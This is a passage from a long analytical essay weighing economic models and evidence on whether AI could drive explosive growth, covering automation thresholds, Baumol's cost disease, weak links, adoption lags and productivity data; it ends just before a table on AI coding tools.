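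Their scenario closest to the Boom Loop starts with an AI that improves itself until its intelligence explodes. Even then, output explodes only if physical work is unnecessary or the AI can rapidly improve the technology for doing it. They considered the first condition implausible. The second is the Boom Loop's third link, in which better AI speeds up research in other fields, so the loop would still need that link even if it started with a runaway AI.

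### Growth from cheap artificial workers

Erdil and Besiroglu had a second argument that needs no new ideas at all. If a computer can do a person's job and costs less than the person earns in a year, it can soon pay for a second computer, and the artificial workforce can multiply. They calculated how cheap such workers would have to be for the economy to grow more than 30% a year:

cost per worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

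where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests.

They estimated the cost from a rough figure for the human brain of 10^15 calculations per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. In 2023, a dollar of computing hardware could do about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year, so an artificial worker as efficient as a brain would need about $15,000 of hardware. By their formula, investing 20% of output would be enough for explosive growth, and Western countries have often invested that much.

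The conclusion depends on the brain estimate, which is very uncertain. If the brain does ten times as many calculations as estimated, each worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. Hardware prices had been halving about every two and a half years, so eight years of progress would roughly cancel that difference. If machines wore out at about 30% a year, the required saving rate would double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. The calculation also leaves out robots, and an industrial welding robot alone cost on the order of $100,000. Finally, it assumes that enormous demand would not push up the price of chips.

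A subtler objection is that demand might not keep up with output. When a human population doubles, so does the number of customers, who can buy more of the same houses and meals. Artificial workers would mainly serve the existing people, each of whom would have to consume vastly more. Erdil and Besiroglu replied that raising everyone to the living standards of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. That leaves a lot of room for consumption to grow, though it gives little indication of how quickly people's spending would change.

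Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is that AI could cause a one-time rise in output. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and people move to the remaining 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. If people are left with 25% of tasks and the elasticity is only one-third, output still rises eightfold. Both results assume practically unlimited AI labor. The supply was far smaller in 2023, when Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-level workers.

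They then gave each of nine objections a probability of preventing explosive growth. They gave regulation, slow automation, and shortages of inputs such as land and energy a 10% to 33% chance each. They gave unexpectedly poor returns to research only a 1% to 10% chance, partly because the argument from cheap workers does not depend on research. They reasoned that the world could expand its built-up area about 100-fold and its energy use about 1,000-fold before reaching hard limits. At 30% growth a year, a 100-fold expansion would take less than 18 years, so explosive growth could begin well before the land ran out, but it could not last long unless the economy used resources more efficiently.

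Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that if AI able to replace human workers arrives this century, explosive growth in the same period is "about as likely as not" (33% to 66% on their scale). They separately put the chance that widespread automation and explosive growth would both happen at about even, which implies that they thought such AI very likely.

Pethokoukis (2023), in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*, responded to the estimate with "I'll take it!" and described the process as a "flywheel of progress". He had thus encountered the economic half of the Boom Loop more than two years before OpenAI said that a model had helped to create itself. In this version, Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that AI able to replace workers was available at the start, and did not model how AI research might produce it.

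### GATE and the case for enormous investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) also models how spending on AI makes it more capable. In the model, part of the world's output pays for chips, chip factories, and research on hardware and software. These investments increase "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Some of this compute trains AI systems to do more kinds of tasks, and the rest runs them as digital workers. These workers produce output alongside people, machines and natural resources, and part of that output is reinvested in AI.

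*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes results from a model in which an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions, aiming to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. In these results, growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks, and it passed 30% a year when AI could do about 50% to 70% of them.

The model's builders suspected it was missing forces that slow growth, so they added three optional ones. These assume that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and that workers who lose tasks to AI never move to other tasks. With all three included, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

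But GATE's near-term predictions are poor. With the default settings, world growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners had announced $500 billion for their Stargate data centers, then one of the largest AI projects.

Potlogea and Ho treated the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and automating their work would be hugely valuable. But the gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model. GATE assumes that every task can be automated with enough computing and that AI can replace physical labor without robots. An investor who doubts either assumption could reasonably spend much less. Adding developers' incentives and investors' doubts to the model lowered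 the planner's initial investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%, so these factors don't explain the gap.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's results are not Epoch's own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The results depend heavily on how much more computing it takes to automate the hardest tasks than the easiest ones. The wider this gap, the longer automation takes, ranging from a few years to decades. The results also depend heavily on the cost of expanding chip production quickly and on how easily AI's work can substitute for people's.

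GATE also leaves out the link that matters most to Pethokoukis, AI's effect on research in medicine, materials and other fields outside computing. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that adding this effect would often make output infinite by a fixed date, and the model's planner cannot sensibly choose among infinite amounts of consumption. The omission makes the growth figures more cautious in one respect. It also means that explosive growth in GATE comes from a larger workforce rather than from AI making invention easier.

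GATE also does not allow AI software to improve rapidly on its own. According to Potlogea and Ho, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%. If a lab depended that heavily on the rest of the economy, it could never have the software-only loop that Forethought considered as likely as not.

### What automated AI research adds

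The model closest to the full Boom Loop is in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. The model links AI research, hardware research, research in the rest of the economy and ordinary production. Better chips and algorithms help researchers in every field, and higher output pays for more research and more chips.

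*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, gives the condition for explosive growth: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labor's share of the economy, the returns to research in each kind of technology, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI can do. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough.

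A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI takes over a share f of human tasks in every sector, and the amount of AI labor then rises by 1%. The table shows how much additional AI labor this increase produces by each route, using the returns to research given earlier (about 5 for computer hardware, 1.2 for AI software and 0.32 for technology in general).

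| Route back to more AI labor | Gain in percent | Gain if f is 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 5 × f | 0.65 |
| Better AI software | 1.2 × f | 0.16 |
| More output from AI workers, which buys more chips | 1 × f | 0.13 |
| Better technology elsewhere, which raises output and buys more chips | 0.5 × f | 0.06 |
| Total | 7.7 × f | 1.00 |

The last route has a value of 0.5 instead of 0.32 because higher output also pays for more ordinary machines, which raise output further. At a share of 13%, each 1% increase in AI labor leads to another 1% increase, and at any higher share growth accelerates.

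Below the threshold, the loop still multiplies growth. If each gain leads to another half as large, the gains add up to twice the first, and if each is nine-tenths as large as the last, they add up to ten times the first. The effect therefore rises steeply near the threshold. Davidson and colleagues found that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and that automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive.

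Chips account for almost two-thirds of the loop in this calculation, so the 13% threshold depends heavily on the extraordinary past improvement in computer hardware. The threshold would rise to about 27% if the returns to hardware research fell from 5 to 1, and to about 37% if chips stopped improving. Innovation in the rest of the economy, which gets much of Pethokoukis's attention, accounts for the smallest part of the loop, although it may matter a great deal to people's lives.

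The network also changes what the uncertain estimates of r for AI software mean. Suppose r for software is 0.8, so that a fully automated AI lab would gradually slow down on its own. By the same arithmetic, automating about 3% of tasks in the other sectors would supply the missing 0.2. The software loop could then sustain itself with help from the rest of the economy, but its speed would be limited by how fast people can design, build and pay for chips.

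Explosive growth could still be far off after the economy crossed the threshold, since output might take many decades to diverge if the economy were only just past it. In one rough calculation, Davidson and colleagues combined full automation of AI software research with a little automation elsewhere and got a singularity within six years. They call their overall result "a statement about possibility". Korinek did this research at the University of Virginia and now works at the Anthropic Institute.

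The weakest assumption is that people's tasks never become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues borrowed it from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which each doubling of AI labor raises output by the same percentage, however abundant that labor already is. Aghion and colleagues had pointed out that Zeira's model conflicts with history. In the model, if machines' share of production rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the same technological progress would produce 40% faster growth. Machines have taken over a wide range of work since the Industrial Revolution, yet during most of the twentieth century neither the growth rate nor capital's share of income rose much.

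One possible explanation is that people kept inventing new tasks for themselves as machines took the old ones. Another is that the remaining human tasks act as weak links, which limit output even when AI labor is nearly free. Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks matter, but find that AI could overcome them if it took over new tasks quickly enough. Past automation also left people doing most of the research on chips and software, where the feedback is strongest. History is therefore a good reason to distrust the 13% threshold, but it does not show that the feedback is absent.

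### Adoption in the models

Set beside the five links of the Boom Loop, the models cover very different parts of it.

| Model | AI improves AI | AI speeds up other research | Firms adopt AI | Output pays for more AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Only in the example of self-improving AI | Yes | Assumed | Yes, through investment in machines |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Assumed, since capable AI already exists | Yes, in the first argument | Assumed, though they discuss delays | Yes |
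| *GATE* | Partly, through spending on AI research | No | Assumed, with an option for workers who cannot change tasks | Yes |
| Davidson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes |

None of these models explains how a hospital or a construction firm reorganizes itself around AI. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI "automates" is the share it can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Erdil and Besiroglu tested investments that take a few years to become productive and found that these delays lowered growth only slightly. But a firm can buy AI and still take far longer to change how it works.

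Even a very large gain from AI would look like a boom only if firms realized it quickly. Suppose AI raised output eightfold, the low end of Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates of a one-time gain. If firms took eight years to realize that gain, it would add about 30 percentage points to annual growth. If they took 40 years, it would add a little over 5 points. Over 80 years, it would add only 2.6 points, which would still more than double the long-run growth rate but fall far short of explosive growth.

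## Tasks that AI does not speed up

Even if every firm adopted AI at once, output would still depend on work that AI does not speed up. A hospital with excellent software still needs nurses, and a chip that AI designs overnight still has to be made in a factory. Many economists doubt the Boom Loop for this reason, arguing that the better AI gets at some tasks, the more the remaining tasks hold the economy back.

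### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described one version of the problem in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes four people half an hour, as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces far more. Musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to rise along with everyone else's, and concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, shifts spending toward sectors where productivity grows slowly, so the sectors that improve fast shrink as a share of the economy.

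The elasticity of substitution determines how far spending shifts. Suppose people spend half their income on digital services and half on personal care, and the elasticity between them is 0.5. If AI cuts the price of digital services to a hundredth, people use ten times as much of them relative to care (the square root of 100). Because the price has fallen further than use has risen, digital services drop from 50% of spending to about 9%. A 20% improvement in digital services would have added about 10 percentage points to growth before the price fell, but adds less than two afterward. If the elasticity were 2, people would use 10,000 times as much relative to care, and digital services would take up 99% of spending. The cost disease therefore occurs only if the elasticity is below one.

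Computers have followed the low-elasticity pattern. They have improved 100-million-fold since the early 1970s, but US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Jones explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines what businesses pay for computing as a share of all the income they generate. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computers had become widespread.

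This is strong evidence that one input can improve enormously without much effect on the whole economy, but it is weaker evidence about AI. People in 1995 didn't expect a faster computer to choose which matrix to work on, whereas AI might make that kind of choice.

### Weak links

Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, named after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. These rubber seals turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The shuttle's other parts worked, but it was still lost, and improving those parts, such as the engines, would not have saved it.

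An example with numbers shows what weak links do to growth. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labor, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Let C be the amount of cognitive work and P the amount of everything else, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output Y follows

1/Y = (1/3)/C + (2/3)/P

If AI doubles the amount of cognitive work, output rises 20%. A tenfold increase raises output 43%, and unlimited cognitive work raises it 50%. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first tenfold increase. After that, further improvement in AI would add at most another 5% to output, however long it continued, unless AI also learned to do some of the other work.

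In general, if AI makes tasks that account for a share s of spending free, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At 0.5 the exponent is one, so the formula shrinks to 1/(1 − s).

| What AI makes free | Rise in output if σ = 0.25 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Tasks worth 5% of GDP | 1.7% | 5% | 17% |
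| All cognitive work, a third of GDP | 14% | 50% | 238% |
| All human work, two-thirds of GDP | 44% | 200% | 2,600% |

Spread over ten years, the 50% gain adds about 4 percentage points to annual growth and then stops. At an elasticity of 0.75, the same automation adds about 13 points a year for a decade, which most people would call a boom. At 0.25, it adds just over one point a year.

Surveys of past research put the elasticity between capital and labor at around 0.5. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be the same or lower, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which raises the measured capital-labor elasticity. But economists have estimated that elasticity from ordinary changes in wages and prices, and nobody has seen how firms and customers respond when a third of all work becomes nearly free.

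Jones seems to have moved to a lower elasticity. The January draft used 0.5, but *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July reply by the blogger Bayesian Investor, gives the paper's elasticity as 0.2. Conversable Economist reports another of Jones's calculations, in which AI replaces half of all inputs to the economy and GDP rises only 19%. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, while at 0.5 the same automation would double GDP.

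### Where the displaced workers go

The formula also understates the optimists' case by holding the amount of other work fixed, when people whose jobs AI takes could move into that work. If all the cognitive workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, physical labor would double. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, output would then double instead of rising by half. Over ten years, that would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth instead of 4.

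The same effect explains the 100-fold rise in output that Erdil and Besiroglu got from automating 90% of tasks. The formula alone gives a tenfold rise, but they also assumed that all workers move into the remaining tenth of tasks, which multiplies the work done there by ten.

How well people can move between jobs depends partly on how much time they have. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gave an extreme example in an interview with Epoch AI. If AI provided medical services for free, a neurosurgeon might have to become a plumber, and neither the surgeon's training nor the hospital's equipment would be worth much in plumbing. The smaller gain may therefore be more accurate over a decade, but the larger one becomes more plausible over several decades, because new workers can train for whatever jobs remain.

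### Why new automation renews the gain

One round of automation raises output once, but further rounds can raise it again. Suppose AI makes 5% of spending free this year. People then spend that money on other things, which make up all spending next year. If AI makes 5% of that spending free, output rises by another 5%. Baumol's cost disease helps growth here because it keeps raising the value of automating the remaining tasks.

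Jones and Tonetti found that past growth depended on machines taking over new tasks. They calculated that total factor productivity in private business would not have grown at all since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task. Machines would have become very good at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have mattered less and less.

Automation can in principle outweigh the Baumol effect indefinitely. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by accumulating data from the tasks they do. As long as they improve at new tasks about as fast as at old ones, they take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the effect, and capital's share of income rises even though the tasks complement each other. The model shows that fast growth is possible despite weak links, but not how fast machines take over new tasks in practice.

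### A slow explosion

Free labor is also different from new ideas, which the Boom Loop depends on. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, machines gradually take over tasks in both research and production, at a pace fitted to US data from 1950 to 2023. Firms hand a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The firm gains nothing at first, but it gains later because machines have been improving at least 5% a year faster than people. At that rate, a machine that costs the same as a worker today will do the job for half the worker's cost in about 14 years.

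Growth in this model accelerates for at least 75 years, and in the main case it eventually explodes. But output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and 19% higher by 2060. In the feedback formula g = g0 × Y^ε, the model has an ε of about 0.4 and growth starts at 1.4% a year, so output would take 178 years to become infinite.

Jones and Tonetti considered three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people keep a small share of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If people keep some tasks forever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. But the three paths are almost the same for 75 years. At this pace of automation, whether machines could ever do tasks like comforting a patient with dementia has very little bearing on growth this century.

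The model's weakest part is its record of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, and they warned that better estimates could change the results. They also tested a one-time 25% increase in research productivity on top of the historical trend. This made output after 20 years 22% higher than under steady growth, compared with 4% without the increase. They called the 25% figure somewhat arbitrary, and it is small next to the rough doubling that METR found in the pace of progress at Anthropic, though that doubling was confined to AI. If AI helped the rest of science even half as much, the growth explosion would be considerably faster.

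### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas made the fullest case against a boom in the near future. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding and will keep doing so, but they call growth above 10% in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They think a more reasonable baseline is 4% to 5%, still more than twice the long-run trend. They stress that their numbers are very uncertain and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

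They begin by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, because most readers have better intuitions about levels than about growth rates. Doubling sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. A tenfold rise takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people 100 times as rich as today. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 would then take about 6% a year, and a tenfold rise would take about 25%.

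This is a useful check on careless forecasts but a weak argument against explosive growth, because the disagreement is about whether something so far outside people's experience could happen. Someone in 1800 would also have found a 17-fold rise in income absurd.

Moll and Imas then concede that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10%, and that a textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labor. Suppose machines do all the work, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy invests 30% of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.05, or 10% a year, and output grows at the same rate. With numbers closer to today's, 33 cents of output per dollar of capital and 20% investment, growth would be under 2%. So even full automation produces a boom only if machines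 quickly produce enough to cover the cost of replacing them.

The main argument is that fast growth in practice requires five things to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the economy's value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

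Baumol's cost disease bears on the assumption about spending. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods" as things people may buy more of as everything else gets cheaper. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes a relational sector, in which the human provider is part of what the customer pays for. He expects workers to move into it much as 40% of the American workforce once moved off the farms. Relational goods are an unusually hard bottleneck to remove, because better robots don't help. But they limit growth only to the extent that people prefer human attention to the other things they could buy, so this limit would not be a bad outcome.

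The worry that too few people could buy the extra output is less convincing. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* asks who would buy it if AI did most of the work and wages collapsed. Firms that expected weak sales might stop investing, and output could even fall. In the Boom Loop, however, much of the extra income is spent on chips and power plants, which also adds to demand. Governments could also tax the owners of machines and distribute the money. A slump is possible during the transition, but lasting poverty seems unlikely in a society that can produce so much.

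Jones has a similar concern about cyberattacks. If the economy is only as strong as its weakest link, an attacker who breaks one link can do a great deal of damage. This means weak links may make AI's risks arrive sooner, even as they slow its benefits.

Moll and Imas are probably too strict in requiring all five assumptions. Their own textbook example produces an explosion from automation and investment, and Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from cheap artificial workers doesn't need new ideas either. The assumptions also tend to hold or fail together. If AI quickly automates work across the whole economy, it very likely automates research too. So if each assumption had a 60% chance of holding, the chance of all five would be higher than the roughly 8% it would be if they were independent.

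Their case rests mostly on the first two assumptions, and it is strong on both. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose AI takes over all cognitive work within ten years and every displaced worker moves smoothly into a physical job. Output doubles over the decade on top of the usual 2% annual growth, so total growth is a little over 9% a year. Even this transition, which is extremely fast by any historical standard, leaves growth below 10%. A somewhat higher elasticity would raise growth above 10%, but only until the transition ended. Sustained double-digit growth requires AI to take over physical work as well.

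They also think AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. Garicano said much the same about people in Silicon Valley, who spend their days with coding, AI's best application. This may well be true, but it only explains why insiders might be wrong and doesn't show that they are.

### Mathematics and medicine

Research has weak links, and some fields have far more than others. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 study of AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, has argued that hard-to-improve steps limit what AI can do for research, according to a survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

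Mathematics has almost none of these steps. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or permit, and software can often check it, so once AI could do the thinking, nothing else delayed results for long. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous one-year record was four.

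djbinder's count shows that research can speed up many times over, which some skeptics doubted. It is not yet evidence of compounding, which would require each batch of results to make the next one easier to get. Some results surely do this, since a new method for one problem often works on another, but the count can't separate that effect from better AI. The sudden rise followed the arrival of better models, so it could reflect a single jump in ability. As AI solves more of the 100 famous problems on the list, the ones left may also be much harder. The direct effect on GDP is small because few firms were waiting for these theorems, though faster algorithms can lower costs almost at once.

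Garicano pointed out that AI can propose any number of new proteins, but none of them is a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it and doctors learn to use it. Suppose finding a promising drug takes four years and testing it in people takes eight. If AI makes the first stage instant, a new drug arrives after eight years instead of twelve, and a better AI would not shorten that time further.

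AI can still help with the second stage by choosing better candidates. If one drug in ten passes its trials today and AI raises this to one in five, the same number of trials produces twice as many medicines. That could be worth more to patients than any plausible rise in GDP, as Conversable Economist suggests in raising the prospect of decades of extra healthy life. But for gains to compound, scientists must build on each other's results over many rounds. A mathematician or an AI can use a new theorem the same afternoon, whereas drug researchers, at eight years per round, have time for fewer than two rounds by 2040.

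Most fields lie between these two. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports research scenarios in which AI takes over all nonphysical work in science. Output only doubles in some fields but rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. By Amdahl's law, output would double if half the work stayed as slow as before, and rise 15-fold if about 7% did.

Much of the innovation that raises living standards, in medicine, energy, materials and construction, is relatively slow. If AI makes innovation compound anywhere in the next few years, it will probably do so first in software and mathematics. In the rest of science, AI will probably help researchers start experiments sooner, but the experiments will take as long as before.

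### Robots and automated laboratories

One reply is that AI won't stay confined to computers. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labor about as well as a typical person by around 2030, while Jones's model implies the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor thinks this difference accounts for nearly all of their disagreement. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labor. Growth would then run into other limits, such as energy.

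Much of the blogger's evidence comes from METR's measurements, which show a steady rise in the length of task that AI can complete, and from research systems that let robots handle objects with more dexterity. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are weak evidence about physical jobs such as rewiring an old building. Moravec's paradox, an old idea in robotics, is another reason for doubt. Tasks that people find easy tend to be hard for machines, because evolution refined walking, seeing and grasping over many millions of years but had very little time to refine algebra. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes physical tasks that would take a very large amount of computing to automate from those that no amount could automate. If all physical tasks are of the first kind, cheap enough computing will eventually remove the bottleneck, and the only question is when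 that happens.

If robots did arrive, the physical economy could grow very quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast factories, mines and power plants could reproduce themselves without human labor. If a fully automated economy concentrated on the industries needed for this, it could double in about a year, even with no better technology than today's. This is a maximum and not a forecast, but it shows that factories are slow today largely because of the labor that goes into building and running them.

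Automated laboratories would speed up chemistry and materials science in the same way, since a robot can prepare and test samples all night. They would help less with medicine, because a robot can't make a tumor grow faster or show within a month whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years. To shorten those waits, regulators would have to accept other evidence, such as early changes in the blood, and be willing to make more mistakes.

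Optimists also answer the computing comparison by saying that earlier inventions did not automate research. Jones's point about scientific instruments shows that some did, but only in part, since a tool such as the microscope left every decision to the scientist. Garicano argues that the gains from AI are modest as long as a person has to check its work, because that person's time is the bottleneck, but that output can jump when the AI can work alone. He expects this to happen one profession at a time, with long stretches in which nothing seems to change.

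### How fast human tasks disappear

The builders of the GATE model, by contrast, accept that weak links matter but think economists overrate them. When Potlogea and Ho strengthened the model's bottlenecks, growth usually still accelerated a great deal.

The Boom Loop model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61 between labor tasks, close to the 0.5 in Jones and Tonetti's more skeptical January draft. Making all cognitive work free would raise output by 87% at an elasticity of 0.61 and by 50% at 0.5. That gap is far too small to explain why the Boom Loop model has growth above 20% within a few years while Jones and Tonetti's has output 4% above trend in 2040. The models differ much more in how quickly machines take over new tasks and how quickly the supply of artificial workers grows.

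In Jones and Tonetti's equations, automating a share x of the remaining human tasks each year adds about x/(1 − σ) to growth, if machines do the automated tasks almost for free and people move to the tasks that are left. The table gives the result in percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that human tasks have been disappearing at about 1.7% a year since 1950.

| Human tasks automated each year | Time to halve the human tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
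|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 years | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 14 years | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| 10% | 7 years | 12.5 | 20.0 | 25.4 |

The figure in the first row is already part of the existing trend. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is also higher than what the US economy achieved, so Jones and Tonetti had to assume that other influences on productivity were getting worse by about 1.5% a year. An elasticity of 0.2 fits the record more naturally, which supports the skeptics.

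But in the table, the pace matters more than the elasticity. Going from the skeptics' elasticity to GATE's doubles the effect of automation, while going from the historical pace to 10% a year multiplies it by six. Jones's own work supports this. According to Bayesian Investor, one of Jones's scenarios has machines improving everywhere as fast as computer chips have, and growth in it reaches 13% by 2040 even with an elasticity of 0.2.

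The dispute is therefore mainly about how fast tasks are automated, especially physical tasks, since cognitive work alone runs out too soon. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* makes the fair objection that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model. The model extends the pace of automation from the era of tractors and spreadsheets, and its data end in 2023 at the latest. The optimists' evidence is more recent but comes mostly from tasks on a computer. Based on the evidence from either side so far, 10% growth by 2040 would require human tasks to disappear at least three times as fast as they have since 1950, in kitchens and on building sites as well as in offices.

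## Adoption and the productivity figures

Firms must adopt AI for a task before it can do the work, and the result appears in official statistics later still. By late 2026, US productivity had been growing faster than its recent average for more than three years, and economists disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

### What a firm has to change

In *The AI Moment?* (2026), Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gave the example of firms that use AI to process loan applications. Buying the software takes less time than reorganizing the work around it. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to approve a loan, and the file spends most of that time waiting for the next department. AI that checks the documents in a minute instead of a day cuts the total to 29 days. To cut it to 10 days, the bank would have to let every department work on the file at once, which means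 changing who does what.

Staff then need training, particularly on when to overrule the software. The bank may also have to digitize old records and replace computer systems that can't exchange data, and this complementary investment can cost more than the AI. Regulation adds another delay, because US lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, so a bank can't leave the decision to a model whose outputs it can't reliably explain. Measured productivity rises only when the bank makes more loans with the same staff, or the same number of loans with fewer staff.

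Daly found that AI saved these firms time and money without transforming the process. She compared this to replacing a steam-powered motor with an electric one and leaving the factory floor unchanged. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

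### How long electricity took

In Daly's account, Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry established the principles of electric power between the 1820s and the 1840s. Thomas Edison made electric lighting a commercial product in 1879, and Nikola Tesla developed an alternating-current motor in the 1880s. The "unit drive", which gives each machine its own motor, began to spread in the 1900s and transformed factories in the 1920s. Strong productivity growth followed between 1920 and 1940, nearly a century after the basic discoveries.

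A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through long shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. The unit drive gave each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order the work was done. To do this, they had to rebuild the factory and retrain its workers.

What the precedent predicts for AI depends on the starting date. Daly dates AI's foundations to the 1930s through the 1950s, and her timeline matches the machine learning of the 1990s with Edison's lighting. Factories were transformed about 40 years after Edison's lighting, and the same gap after 1990 would end around 2030. If the gap started with ChatGPT's release in 2022, it would end in the 2060s. Daly put question marks in place of a date for AI's equivalent transformation.

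AI is also easier to adopt than electricity was in some ways. Firms can use it over their existing internet connections, and it can write much of the software that connects it to their records. But it can't make a department agree to give up its work, and that kind of reorganization took up much of the time when firms adopted electricity.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why a new general-purpose technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Firms spend years on new processes, training and software. Much of this work creates something valuable that statisticians don't count as output, even though they count the hours spent on it.

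Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit. It moves 10 of them to redesigning its operations, so output drops to 90 and measured productivity falls 10%, although everyone is working as hard as before. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production, and each produces 15% more, so output rises to 115. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like the letter J.

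In the example, measured productivity rises 28% from its low point but ends only 15% above where it started. A few years of very fast growth in a "harvest" phase would therefore overstate how fast the economy could keep growing.

The theory is hard to test, because weak productivity figures can mean that firms are investing in change or that AI isn't helping them. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was unsure which applied to AI, writing "Maybe there is a J-curve effect" but also "Maybe not" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Separate evidence on what happens inside firms would help.

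### Writing code and shipping it

Software is a good place to look because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. It combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools.

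The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on an assigned task alone. The team matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. Current non-adopters would have been a less reliable comparison because some were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The team then measured how much the adopters' output had increased 21 to 30 weeks after they started using the tool.

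People often adopt a tool just as a busy period begins, which could make any tool look useful. As a check, the team applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect, while adoption of Docker, a popular tool, was followed by a 23% rise in activity. The effects of AI agents were several times larger.

The table shows the percentage increase from each generation at successive stages of production. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request submits changes for other developers to review.

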